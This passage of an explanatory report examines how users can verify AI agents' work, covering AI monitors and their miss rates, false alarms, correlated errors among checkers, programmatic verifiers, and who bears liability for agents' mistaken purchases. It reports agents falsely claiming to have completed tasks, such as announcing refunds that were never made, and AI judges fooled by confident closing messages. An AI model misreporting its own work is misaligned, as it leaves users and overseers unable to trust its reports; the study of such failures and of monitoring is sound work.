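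### When the reason to delegate is also the obstacle to checking

A blind person has most reason to use an agent when a website works badly with a screen reader. If the result appears only on that website, the same fault prevents them from checking the agent's work. The Polish speaker on the Chinese website was in the same position, and so is anyone who delegates a form because they find it hard to follow.

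Screen reader users may still be better off with an agent than without one. In the Morae interviews, people completed only a quarter of the tasks with a screen reader alone, so an agent that sometimes fails compares well. This argument is strong for tasks like adding page numbers to a document. It is weaker when money or a deadline is involved, because people who can't complete a task with a screen reader usually know it and can look for help. In the field study, 113 of the agent's 484 completion reports (23%) were for tasks it had plainly failed, and a user who believed those reports would have had no reason to look for help.

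Blind users can also be careful checkers. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues noticed that blind participants often repeated an action to confirm that it had worked before moving on, which sighted participants rarely did. This habit prevented mistakes but took time. It is harder to apply to an agent's actions, because repeating a purchase to confirm it would buy the item twice.

The dilemma is also much less severe when the result reaches the user in an accessible form. Suppose a train company's booking page is unusable with a screen reader, but its confirmation email gives the date, stations and price in plain text. A blind passenger gains a lot from having an agent make the booking and can check it in a minute. If the company sent the ticket as an image instead, the passenger would gain just as much but could check very little. Here, the passenger's ability to check the booking depends on the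 format the company chose, which neither the passenger nor the agent's provider controls.

Some participants in the diary study avoided using an agent for the riskiest tasks, which limits the possible losses. But it means doing without an agent for banking and personal documents, where many blind people would most like to manage without a sighted helper. An agent could read a blind customer's bank letters and pay the bills without a neighbor seeing the balance. If the customer then has to ask the neighbor whether the agent paid the right amount, they lose that privacy. A text message from the bank with the payee and the amount would let them check the payment alone.

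## Can a second AI do the checking for the user?

A blind customer who would rather not ask a neighbor about a bill could ask a second AI, much as blind people already compare one photo app with another. The second AI would be available late at night, and it could read an agent's whole trace faster than a tired carer could find the right email.

The family that switched phone plans could get this kind of help before day ten in three ways, each of which would miss different things. They could ask the agent whether it did everything they wanted. They could give the trace and the new contract to a different model. Or they could use a fixed program, with no language model in it, that compares the phone numbers on the old account with those on the new order and warns them if one is missing.

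### Asking the agent about its own work

The easiest check is to ask an AI for an explanation, but this may be worse than no help. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group got the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

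The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people with the full article, but people with the explanations were less likely to notice a wrong answer. For complicated answers, the full article may still be the safest choice.

In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) report an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure…" prompt users to verify an agent's output. Users who verified it through the agent's explanations reported less trust and reliance than those who went to the sources, though they found the process smoother. By contrast, Irons and colleagues found that explanations encouraged too much trust. This may be because their explanations came from a model told to justify the answer, while an explanation that follows an admission of doubt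 may sound less convincing. For someone checking an agent, the number of missed errors matters more than reported trust, and the explanations did badly on that measure.

Asking the same model to look for a specific kind of problem works better. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) took 91 short tax cases and made 108 versions containing a contradiction. One case says that Alice and Bob file separately, and the altered version adds that they file jointly. Six models had to calculate the tax, or return no answer if the facts didn't determine one. In a separate request, the same models had to say whether the facts were complete and consistent.

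Four of the six calculated 89% to 97% of the original cases to within 10% of the correct tax. This is how those four handled the contradictions:

| What the four models did | Share of contradictory cases |
|---|---|
| Declined to answer when asked to calculate | 0–15% |
| Gave the answer to the original case, with no warning | 63–76% |
| Reported the contradiction when asked to check the facts | 75–83% |

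Running the calculation three times and looking for disagreement exposed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. The models could detect most of them but rarely reported them while doing the task.

The wording of the question also matters. The six models wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the original cases, but on average they reported a missing fact in 80%. A user who asked whether anything was wrong would have got a warning about most of the good cases. The four stronger models caught at least 95% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of conflicts over dependents, partly because having a child doesn't always mean having a dependent.

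This kind of check is useful before an agent files a return, since clients' records often conflict. But it does little to show whether the agent then applied the law correctly, and current agents often misapply it on some line of the return. Because the same model does both jobs, a problem it can't recognize can also go unnoticed both times.

### Giving the trace to another model

A different model isn't judging its own work, but a confident report can still fool it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that sometimes told a customer about a refund that wasn't in the database. Five AI judges read the conversations and decided whether the agent had finished the task.

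Advani scored the judges by how often they rated a false completion report as more suspicious than a real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. A simple statistical program trained on word patterns scored 0.83, but only about 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

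AgentMonBench, an October 2026 test with three sets of 100 examples, uses newer models and a harder task. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to act as monitors and find the decisions in a software project that its user should review.

| Test set | What the monitor reads | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Code, and a task description from which the researchers deleted a few requirements | Important behavior in the code that the description no longer mentions (484 cases) |
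| SilentSwap | A complete description, and code with five altered behaviors | Each place where the code departs from the description (500 cases) |
| FeedbackTrace | A real session with a coding agent, up to the moment before the user objected | The decision that the user objected to (100 cases) |

The SilentSwap changes are designed to be silent errors. For example, one makes a program that should accept only exact answers also accept answers with a similar meaning. AI tools proposed each change, made it with as little new code as possible, and wrote a test to detect it. The researchers kept a change only if the software still passed all its existing tests. The new test also had to pass on the original code, fail with that change alone, pass with only the other four changes, and fail with all five. These checks ensured that each change was real and that a monitor could find it separately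 from the others. Two human reviewers agreed on the descriptions of 468 of the 500 changes.

The researchers also tried organizing the evidence before the monitor read it. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, uses a fixed program in three stages:

1. It splits the code or trace into small pieces and records where each came from.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity. In a trace, these are the user's demand, the agent's actions and the agent's reply.
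3. It groups activities by task and links the related ones.

In the family's case, the monitor would see the request to "keep everyone's number" alongside the order for two transfers and the message that the switch was complete. It would still have to notice that the order covered only two of the three numbers.

Three of the scores measure how well this worked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The requirements score combines how many of the monitor's findings were right with how many of the deleted requirements it found, with half credit for partial matches. The location score measures how closely the lines of code the monitor named overlapped with the altered lines. The decision score is 1 if the monitor identified the decision the user objected to, why it mattered, and what the user should confirm, and 0.5 if it got only part of this right. The first number in each cell is the score with the ordinary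 code or trace, and the second is with organized evidence.

| Monitor | Requirements | Location | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
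| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

Organizing the evidence helped most with finding the altered code and much less with recognizing decisions that would bother the user. Even with that help, the best monitors missed many problems. Kimi K3 failed to fully identify 258 of the 484 deleted requirements. GLM-5.3 failed to locate 111 of the 500 altered behaviors and to fully identify 55 of the 100 disputed decisions, though it had the relevant evidence for all 55. Some programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly produced evidence of an error and then misread it.

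These figures depend partly on AI graders, and a second grader counted slightly more failures. The monitors ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low, so they could probably do better. But the disputed decisions include only problems that a user eventually noticed, which may make the monitors look better than they are.

### False alarms

A monitor can catch nearly every problem by raising an alarm in nearly every session. Sun and colleagues tested three monitors on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. With organized evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the first group and 84% of the second. GLM-5.3 was more selective, raising an alarm in 54% of the first group and 16% of the second.

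If GLM-5.3's rates applied to 100 hotel bookings, five of which contained an error, it would flag about 18 bookings, but only about three of those would contain an error. A user who spent ten minutes checking each flagged booking would need three hours, compared with almost 17 hours to check all 100. However, she would probably miss two of the five errors, and she might start ignoring the alarms after a dozen false ones.

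Letting the checker block an agent's work avoids that problem, but it can also block correct work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker at the end of simulated retail tasks rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. A family could accept having a correct booking rejected if it meant a short delay, but not if it meant losing the last cheap train ticket.

### Why two checkers can miss the same error

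Adding another checker seems like an easy way to catch the rest. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use error rates of 10% and 5% to show the range. If one checker misses 10% of an agent's errors and the other misses 5%, then:

**Unrelated misses: 10% × 5% = 0.5% of errors get past both**

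**Fully shared misses: 5% of errors get past both**

In the second case, the weaker checker adds nothing, because it misses everything that the better one misses.

Real models share some of their errors, but not all. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The researchers estimate that the three judges provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

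Buying the second checker from a different company doesn't reliably solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared about as many errors whether they came from the same company or different ones. Weaker models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones. However, when more models, including five weak ones, joined the three leading models, the majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5% compared with 93.3%), so a checker also has to be accurate.

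A second AI is more useful when it checks different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an AI judge adds most when it reads something the agent didn't use, and gives the example of an agent and a judge that agree because both rely on one outdated source. In the Microsoft pizza task, a second AI that read only the agent's log would have found the same three items the participant did. It would have had to open the cart to discover that one was missing.

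### Programs that compare records

A fixed program can check the cart directly, and the agent's confident closing message doesn't affect the result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the state of an application agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an AI judge agreed on 95. The AI judge had trouble with mistakes that were tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

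Someone has to write the rule first, though. A program can compare two lists of phone numbers, but it won't find the £58 offer unless someone has thought to make it search for offers.

An AI could write the rules for checking each new task. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested this on three sets of computer tasks. An AI judge wrongly passed 15% to 28% of the failed runs, and checks that an AI wrote in advance did about as badly (17% to 26%). A system that inspected the application before writing its checks wrongly passed 5% to 14% of them. It left 18% to 30% of cases undecided, which a person could then review.

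These checks mostly concern the outcome. Judging an agent's process is harder to automate, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that AI verifiers agreed with people less often about the process than about the outcome. The family's exit fee, for example, came from an error in the process that didn't show up in the outcome until the final bill arrived.

### Who chooses the checker, and who can read its work?

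The agent's provider can supply a checker most easily because it already holds the trace. Anthropic does this with its automated check in Claude Code. But the provider also decides how sensitive the checker is, and it will hear more complaints about false alarms than about errors nobody noticed. A commission that biased the agent could also bias the checker.

A user could choose a checker from another company instead. It would need read-only access to the user's email, shop and bank accounts, which the large banks already allow through authorized connections. The user would have to show the family's bills to one more company and probably pay for the service. If a checker helped a user catch half the errors in $400 bookings with a 1% error rate, it would save an average of $2 per booking. The user would have to make five bookings a month to cover a $10 monthly subscription, even ignoring the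 time spent on false alarms.

The checker's output matters as much as who supplies it. Dennis, who didn't know what a port-in was, would learn little from a green check mark. He could use a message that said "Three numbers on your old account, two on the new order" and linked to both documents. The second AI would have found the evidence, but Dennis could count the numbers himself and so verify that part of the agent's work against documents the agent didn't write. The same approach worked for the people who saw the relevant paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues.

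If the checker reports only "No problems found", Dennis is trusting the second AI instead of the first. That could still be sensible if the checker rarely misses errors, but he can't tell how often it misses them, which makes the checker a credence good too. He could test it by giving it an old order with one number deleted, though one test would prove little. A consumer organization could plant thousands of errors and publish how many each checker missed and how many false alarms it raised.

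### What makes accountants and auditors trustworthy

People have always relied on experts whose work they couldn't check. Few shareholders could audit a company, and they aren't expected to, which is a good reason not to insist that users verify everything themselves. But a second AI's opinion doesn't automatically deserve the trust we give auditors, because that trust depends on more than their skill.

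The agent is more like an accountant who prepares a tax return, and the checker is more like an auditor. Auditors often ask a bank to confirm a company's balance directly instead of accepting the company's copy of the statement. Independence rules bar them from owning shares in the companies they audit. They sign their opinions, and they can lose their licenses or face lawsuits over careless work. In the United States, a public board also inspects samples of listed companies' audits.

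Many of these safeguards were introduced after audits failed. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring them. Companies still pay their own auditors, and some audits still fail. The German payments company Wirecard passed its audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist.

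A second AI could already copy auditors' most useful practice by getting the order from the shop and the payment from the bank. It could also come from a company with no stake in the agent. The other safeguards of auditing would require new institutions, since consumers have no licensed AI checkers to choose from and no inspectors who test them. Inspection would matter more for AI checkers than for auditors because a blind spot in a popular model could affect millions of households at once, rather than one auditor's clients, although the model's maker could also fix it for all of them together.

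No family would hire an auditor for a £54 phone plan, so without an AI checker there is often no check at all. Amina could spot the missing number herself, but she doesn't open the email until day sixteen. A checker that caught only half of such errors would give her a fair chance of being warned by text on day two, with eight days left to save her daughter's number.

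## Who bears the loss when the user is expected to check?

Under the contracts for most consumer agents, the user bears the loss when nobody catches an agent's mistake in time. The user has usually also agreed to check the agent's work.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), people who use its Dots agents are responsible for what the agents do, including every transaction. Users must supervise an agent as closely as the task requires, watch their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment company. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users accept that an action may not turn out as they intended and that they shouldn't rely on it without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic therefore expects every customer to verify actions independently, whatever their skill or eyesight.

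Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) has the broadest wording. People can connect Stripe's digital wallet, Link, to other companies' agents. The terms treat connecting an agent as authorizing its purchases, even those that result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations" or differ from the user's instructions. The only exception is for Stripe's own technical failures.

Some retailers have similar terms. According to Futurism's *Damaged Goods*, Target treats purchases by a Gemini-based shopping agent as "transactions authorized by you". Target also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act as the customer intends, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms.

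| Company | What it offers | Where a user takes a wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No refund promise in its terms for agents | The bank or payment company |
| Anthropic | Liability of at most $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more, where the law allows such a limit | No route in the general terms |
| Link | Up to $500 for problems such as a double charge or a charge the user never approved, but nothing for an agent's wrong choice | The merchant, then the agent's provider |
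| Google | No purchase if the price rises after the user confirms it | The merchant |

A user could easily be sent from one company to another without getting the money back. The merchant may refuse a refund because it delivered what the agent ordered. Link directs the user to the agent's provider, OpenAI directs its users to the bank, and the bank may reply that the user authorized the payment. Even if Anthropic accepted that a $400 mistake was its fault, its liability limit would allow someone paying $20 a month to recover no more than $120.

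In April, Fortune (2026) reported that American Express would protect cardholders from mistaken purchases by registered agents. By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* listed it as the only card company with such protection. Under American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must have sent the company a record of the request that the cardholder approved, and the cardholder must first try to return the item. Someone who asked for a coat under $250 and got one for $400 would have a good claim, but a claim may fail if the request was subjective, such as for the "best" coat.

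### When a mistaken payment counts as unauthorized

US law treats people much better when a thief uses their debit card. Regulation E, which carries out the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains how much a customer can lose after a card is lost or stolen:

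- up to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone
- up to $500 if they take longer but report it within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows the theft
- any amount that the thief takes after those 60 days, until the customer reports it

The higher limits apply only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later payments. The bank can't charge the customer more for being careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card.

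These limits protect people only from unauthorized payments. *Regulation E* (Moyer, 2023) explains that a payment is not unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The customer is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what the customer allowed, according to the official commentary (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*). For example, if someone lends their daughter a debit card to buy milk and she also buys headphones, the bank does not have to refund the headphones.

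Lawyers disagree about whether an agent is in the daughter's position. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats it as largely settled that the user is responsible for what the agent does. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns instead that agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay.

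Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail, since the commentary already covers helpers who exceed their instructions. The regulation's definition of "person" includes companies, so it can cover the provider that runs the agent, even though the software itself isn't a person. If courts rejected that reading, Stripe's wording wouldn't protect Stripe much, because a contract can't raise a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer above the legal limits.

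Until the law is clearer, users who stop trusting an agent should disconnect it and also tell their bank, because the notice to the bank is what matters under Regulation E.

For credit cards, CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lets a cardholder dispute a charge by someone who had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. An agent that the user connected to the card probably has apparent authority. The cardholder can also dispute charges for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. They must send a written notice that reaches the card company within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. They don't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation, which can last up to 90 days.

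This gives an agent's user more room to argue, but if the agent orders a blue sofa instead of a gray one and the shop delivers a blue sofa, the shop has delivered what it agreed to. Goodwin notes that when cardholders do win, the merchant usually bears the loss. Large merchants may be able to pass it on to the agent's provider by contract, but small shops have less bargaining power.

### One $400 mistake

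Suppose two users each ask an agent to start a free trial of an online language course. On March 1, the agent instead buys each of them a year's access for $400. The seller gives refunds for 30 days. The bank or card company sends its statement on March 20, so the 60 days end on May 19. One user notices the mistake on March 3 and the other on June 1.

The last column covers a hypothetical case in which a thief bought the course with a stolen card or login. There was only one theft, and the user discovered it on June 1 and reported it at once.

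| Payment method | Agent's mistake, noticed March 3 | Agent's mistake, noticed June 1 | Theft, noticed June 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | $0 if the seller refunds it, otherwise $400 | $400 | Up to $50 |
| Credit card | $0 if the seller refunds it, otherwise $0 or $400 depending on the dispute | Probably $400 | Up to $50 |
| Bank transfer | $0 if the seller refunds it, otherwise $400 | $400 | Up to $50 |

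A cardholder who overlooks a thief's charges for three months loses at most $50, and the card networks usually waive even that. If an agent makes a mistaken purchase, the cardholder depends on the seller's refund policy, even after catching the mistake in two days.

The credit card user who notices in June has missed the deadline for a billing dispute. A separate rule sometimes lets cardholders raise a complaint about the seller after that deadline, but only over money they still owe on the purchase. That rule doesn't help this user because the seller did nothing wrong.

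The bank transfer in the table is an ordinary electronic one; wire transfers fall under state law instead. According to Goodwin, a wire generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith, even when nobody authorized the payment.

### Britain and the European Union

British and EU customers have much longer to report an unauthorized payment. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, they must report it without undue delay after learning of it, and within 13 months. For a lost or stolen card, they normally pay no more than £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless they were grossly negligent or dishonest. The bank must also prove that the customer authorized the payment, and a record that somebody used the login may not be enough.

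A user who noticed the language course on June 1 would therefore be in time to complain, but the complaint might fail. European banks generally have to confirm an online payment with the customer in two ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint. A user who taps "approve" on a £400 payment has probably authorized it, even if they thought they were starting a free trial. UK credit card users can also claim from the card company when a seller breaks its contract on a purchase of more than £100 and up to £30,000, but that doesn't help when the seller did what the agent asked.

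The most useful protection for agents' users is the 14-day right to cancel most online purchases in the UK and EU without giving a reason. Users therefore don't have to prove whose mistake it was. This right would protect the user who noticed on March 3. But hotel bookings for fixed dates are exempt, and buyers of digital content can lose the right by agreeing to immediate access, which an agent might do without telling the user.

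The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, will also change who can claim for defective software. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim for injury, damaged property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. If a defective agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim against the agent's maker for the cost of recovering them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the $400 course.

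Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software to merchants, says no law in force in the US, EU or UK settles whether an agent's overspending counts as unauthorized. It also says that in a September 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller named liability as one of the open problems.

### Who could avoid the loss most cheaply?

Mastercard has asked whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should cover the cost when an agent buys the wrong pair of briefs. Legal scholars have studied versions of this question for decades.

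In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, which gives that person a reason to avoid it. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff put the test slightly differently, asking who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison.

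For 1,000 purchases of $400 with a 1% error rate, the expected loss is $4,000. The table uses the same illustrative detection rates and checking time as the hotel example. It also assumes the provider could pay 50 cents per purchase for an automated check that stops half of the errors.

| Who checks | Cost of checking | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled users | $3,330 | $668 |
| More skilled users | $3,330 | $2,284 |
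| The provider | $500 | $2,000 |

Checking by either group of users costs more than it saves, while the provider's check saves $1,500 overall. False alarms would reduce that saving, and the 50-cent figure is a guess. But the provider has a further advantage under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test because it can measure the error rate, which most users can't do.

Sometimes, though, the user or the seller can prevent a mistake more easily than the provider can. A user who wants an aisle seat can easily say so. If a seller hides its free trial behind a button that looks like an advertisement, the seller can fix that more easily than anyone else. Calabresi's approach supports making users responsible for some mistakes, but not all.

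Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied similar reasoning to checks and cards in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987) and proposed three principles.

**Loss spreading** is the principle that a loss should fall on whoever can absorb it at the lowest cost. A provider whose agents make a million $400 purchases a year, with a 1% error rate, can expect about 10,000 mistakes and cover them by adding $4 to the price of each purchase. A household can't spread a single $400 loss that way.

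**Loss reduction** favors placing the loss on whoever can prevent it, including by inventing new safeguards. It also matters whether people know about a rule and change their behavior because of it. A provider's lawyers know what its terms say about mistaken purchases, but many users will find out only after they are affected by one.

**Loss imposition** concerns the cost of enforcing the rule. An inquiry into whether someone supervised an agent carefully enough could easily cost more than the $400 in dispute. Cooter and Rubin therefore saw advantages in simple rules with a fixed limit on what consumers pay. Under Regulation E's $50 limit, for example, the bank doesn't have to investigate where the customer kept the PIN.

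By these standards, the duty in OpenAI's terms to provide "oversight appropriate to the task" is a poor rule for small losses. Reasonable people could disagree about what it required for a language course, and the loss would be too small to justify paying a lawyer to settle the question.

### An experiment on liability and verifiability

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets for credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Car repairs are a typical example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. A mechanic can do too little, do too much or charge for work they never did. Similarly, an agent can search three shops when it should have searched twenty, or choose a larger phone plan than a family needs.

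There are two obvious ways to protect the buyer. The seller can be liable for bad work, or the buyer can get a way to see what the seller did. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter compared them in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Some played customers with a problem and others played sellers who could treat it. A round worked like this:

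1. The seller set one price for a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 units to provide, and another for an expensive treatment, which cost 6.
2. The customer decided whether to deal with the seller. The problem was major half the time, but the customer didn't know which kind they had.
3. The seller learned which kind it was, then chose a treatment and which price to charge.
4. The customer received 10 units if the treatment was sufficient and nothing if it wasn't. The cheap treatment worked only for minor problems.

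If the customer and seller didn't deal, each received 1.6 units. Some groups had liability, which required the seller to provide a sufficient treatment. Others had verifiability, which allowed the seller to charge only for the treatment actually provided. Some groups had both protections and some had neither. The researchers also varied whether customers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds and whether sellers competed for customers.

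In theory, either protection should have been enough. Under verifiability, a seller could charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, making a profit of 4 either way. The seller would then have no reason to choose the wrong treatment, and customers could work this out and trust the seller.

In practice, liability greatly improved how well the market worked, while verifiability made little or no difference. Many sellers set prices that earned them more on one treatment than on the other. For example, a seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. That seller has a reason to undertreat customers with major problems, who can see which treatment they got but don't know they needed the other. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it didn't make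 the market more efficient without liability.

An agent's action trace gives users something like the verifiability in the experiment. The trace showed the family that the agent had chosen the £54 phone plan, but not that a better offer existed. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that providers can solve the problem just by showing users more of what agents did.

The lesson carries over to agents only in part. The sellers undertreated customers on purpose, whereas most mistakes by agents earn the provider nothing unless it receives a commission. Many errands also aren't credence goods, because the user can judge the result, as when someone who asked for six eggs receives twelve. The lesson applies best to tax returns, insurance and long contracts.

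The biggest difference is that liability in the laboratory was automatic. The rules prevented sellers from providing too little, so no customer had to notice a problem, find a receipt or file a claim. A provider that promises refunds only to people who ask for them offers much weaker protection.

### The same duty, different losses

To recover money after an agent's mistake, a user usually has to notice it, report it before the deadline and prove it. For a $400 purchase, the average recovery is therefore

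**$400 × chance of noticing × chance of reporting in time × chance of proving it**

where each chance assumes that the user got through the previous stage. The figures below are invented, but they show how moderate differences add up.

| | Well-placed user | Badly placed user |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake | 80% | 40% |
| Reports it in time | 90% | 50% |
| Proves it | 80% | 50% |
| Average recovery | $230 | $40 |
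| Average loss | $170 | $360 |

The two users have the same agent and contract and face the same error, but one loses more than twice as much as the other, even if neither is careless.

Deadlines make some allowances for people's circumstances. Benton explains that under Regulation E, a bank must extend the reporting period for someone who was in the hospital or traveling for a long time. It must also accept a report from another person on the customer's behalf, which helps people who rely on a carer. A run of late shifts like Amina's seems less likely to qualify for an extension, and these extensions don't apply to a shop's refund policy.

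Proof can be hard to provide. When users request a refund, Link asks for any relevant receipts and chat logs or screenshots of their conversation with the agent. Ruth would have to find and send pictures that she can't inspect herself. In the EU, users can formally request the underlying records, but these may arrive too late for a refund.

Payment terms also make less allowance for inexperience than tax penalty rules do. Under these terms, a retired accountant and an 18-year-old with a first bank account are equally responsible for reviewing an agent's work.

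The same mistake also costs more for people who have less money, and they may have had less time to catch it. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey of household finances, 63% of US adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. The other 37% would have to borrow, sell something or leave it unpaid. Someone who put the $400 on a credit card at 22% interest and paid it off over a year would pay about $49 in interest.

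As with credit-file disputes, a provider couldn't see this pattern just by counting refund claims.

### The case for making users responsible

Users should bear the loss in matters of taste, because they know what they want and an agent can't. If someone asks for "a hotel near the beach" and dislikes the one the agent books, it is hard to say that the provider did anything wrong. This argument is weaker when the user gave the agent a written limit and the agent ignored it, because the provider then had the same information as the user.

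Many disputes will fall in between. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler never mentioned the connection time, but practically everyone wants a connection they can make. The provider could build that condition in once for all its users, so it makes little sense to expect each user to think of it.

A second concern is that people who don't pay for mistakes will give careless instructions. Some may also use refunds to get out of purchases they regret. Goodwin expects disappointed buyers to present their regret as a problem with delivery. Other customers would end up paying for both.

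But users can have a reason to be careful without bearing the whole loss. A charge of $50 per mistake would discourage lazy requests, and requiring users to return the item first would discourage false claims. There is also a limit to how careful the threat of a loss can make users. A user who can't read a contract's price table won't start reading it because the loss rises from $50 to $400.

The argument about prices is the strongest of the three. With a 1% error rate, a user who made five $400 purchases a month would cost the provider an average of $20 a month in compensation, enough to double the price of a $20 subscription. Providers might respond by refusing expensive tasks or dropping customers who often file claims, and those customers could include the people who most need an agent.

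However, users already bear that $20 on average, through occasional large losses that don't appear in the subscription price. If the provider had to pay, it would also have a reason to reduce errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same cover would cost $2 a month.

According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the 1978 law's limits on liability gave people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. The card networks later added protections beyond the legal minimum, which they fund through merchant fees. But the association warns that agents looking for lower costs may pay through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). These may offer less protection, and the user might not know which system the agent chose.

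### Five ways to divide the loss

| Arrangement | Who pays for an agent's $400 mistake | What the user still has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider liability | The provider | Notice it and claim | Higher prices or refused tasks |
| Shared liability | The user pays $50 and the provider $350 | Notice it and claim | Disputes over what counts as a mistake |
| Insurance | The insurer, after any excess | Notice it, claim and meet the conditions | Excludes vague requests |
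| Spending cap of $100 | Nobody, because the purchase fails | Set the cap, unless it is on by default | Blocks wanted purchases and allows small errors |
| Reversible purchases | Nobody, if the user cancels in time | Notice it before the period ends | Doesn't suit last-minute purchases |

**Provider liability** gives the company that can change the agent a reason to improve it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) notes that California now bars developers and users of an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI itself caused the harm. That rule doesn't settle how the developer and the user should share a loss. And when someone runs a free open-source agent on their own computer, there is no provider to hold liable.

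**Shared liability** addresses the concern about careless users and follows the pattern of Regulation E. It would need a clear trigger, such as a purchase that violates a limit in the user's recorded request. A fixed $50 loss is still harder on a poor household than on a rich one, but it is much easier to bear than a $400 loss.

**Insurance** could come from a card company, as with American Express, or from the provider. It spreads the loss, but unequally. With the same 1% error rate on $400 purchases, if users claim only for the errors they find, the more skilled user from the hotel example would receive an average of $2.28 per purchase and the less skilled user $0.67. An insurer that had equal numbers of each and charged everyone the same would need about $1.48 per purchase, before its own costs. The less skilled user would pay more than twice what they got back, subsidizing the user who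 was already better at catching errors.

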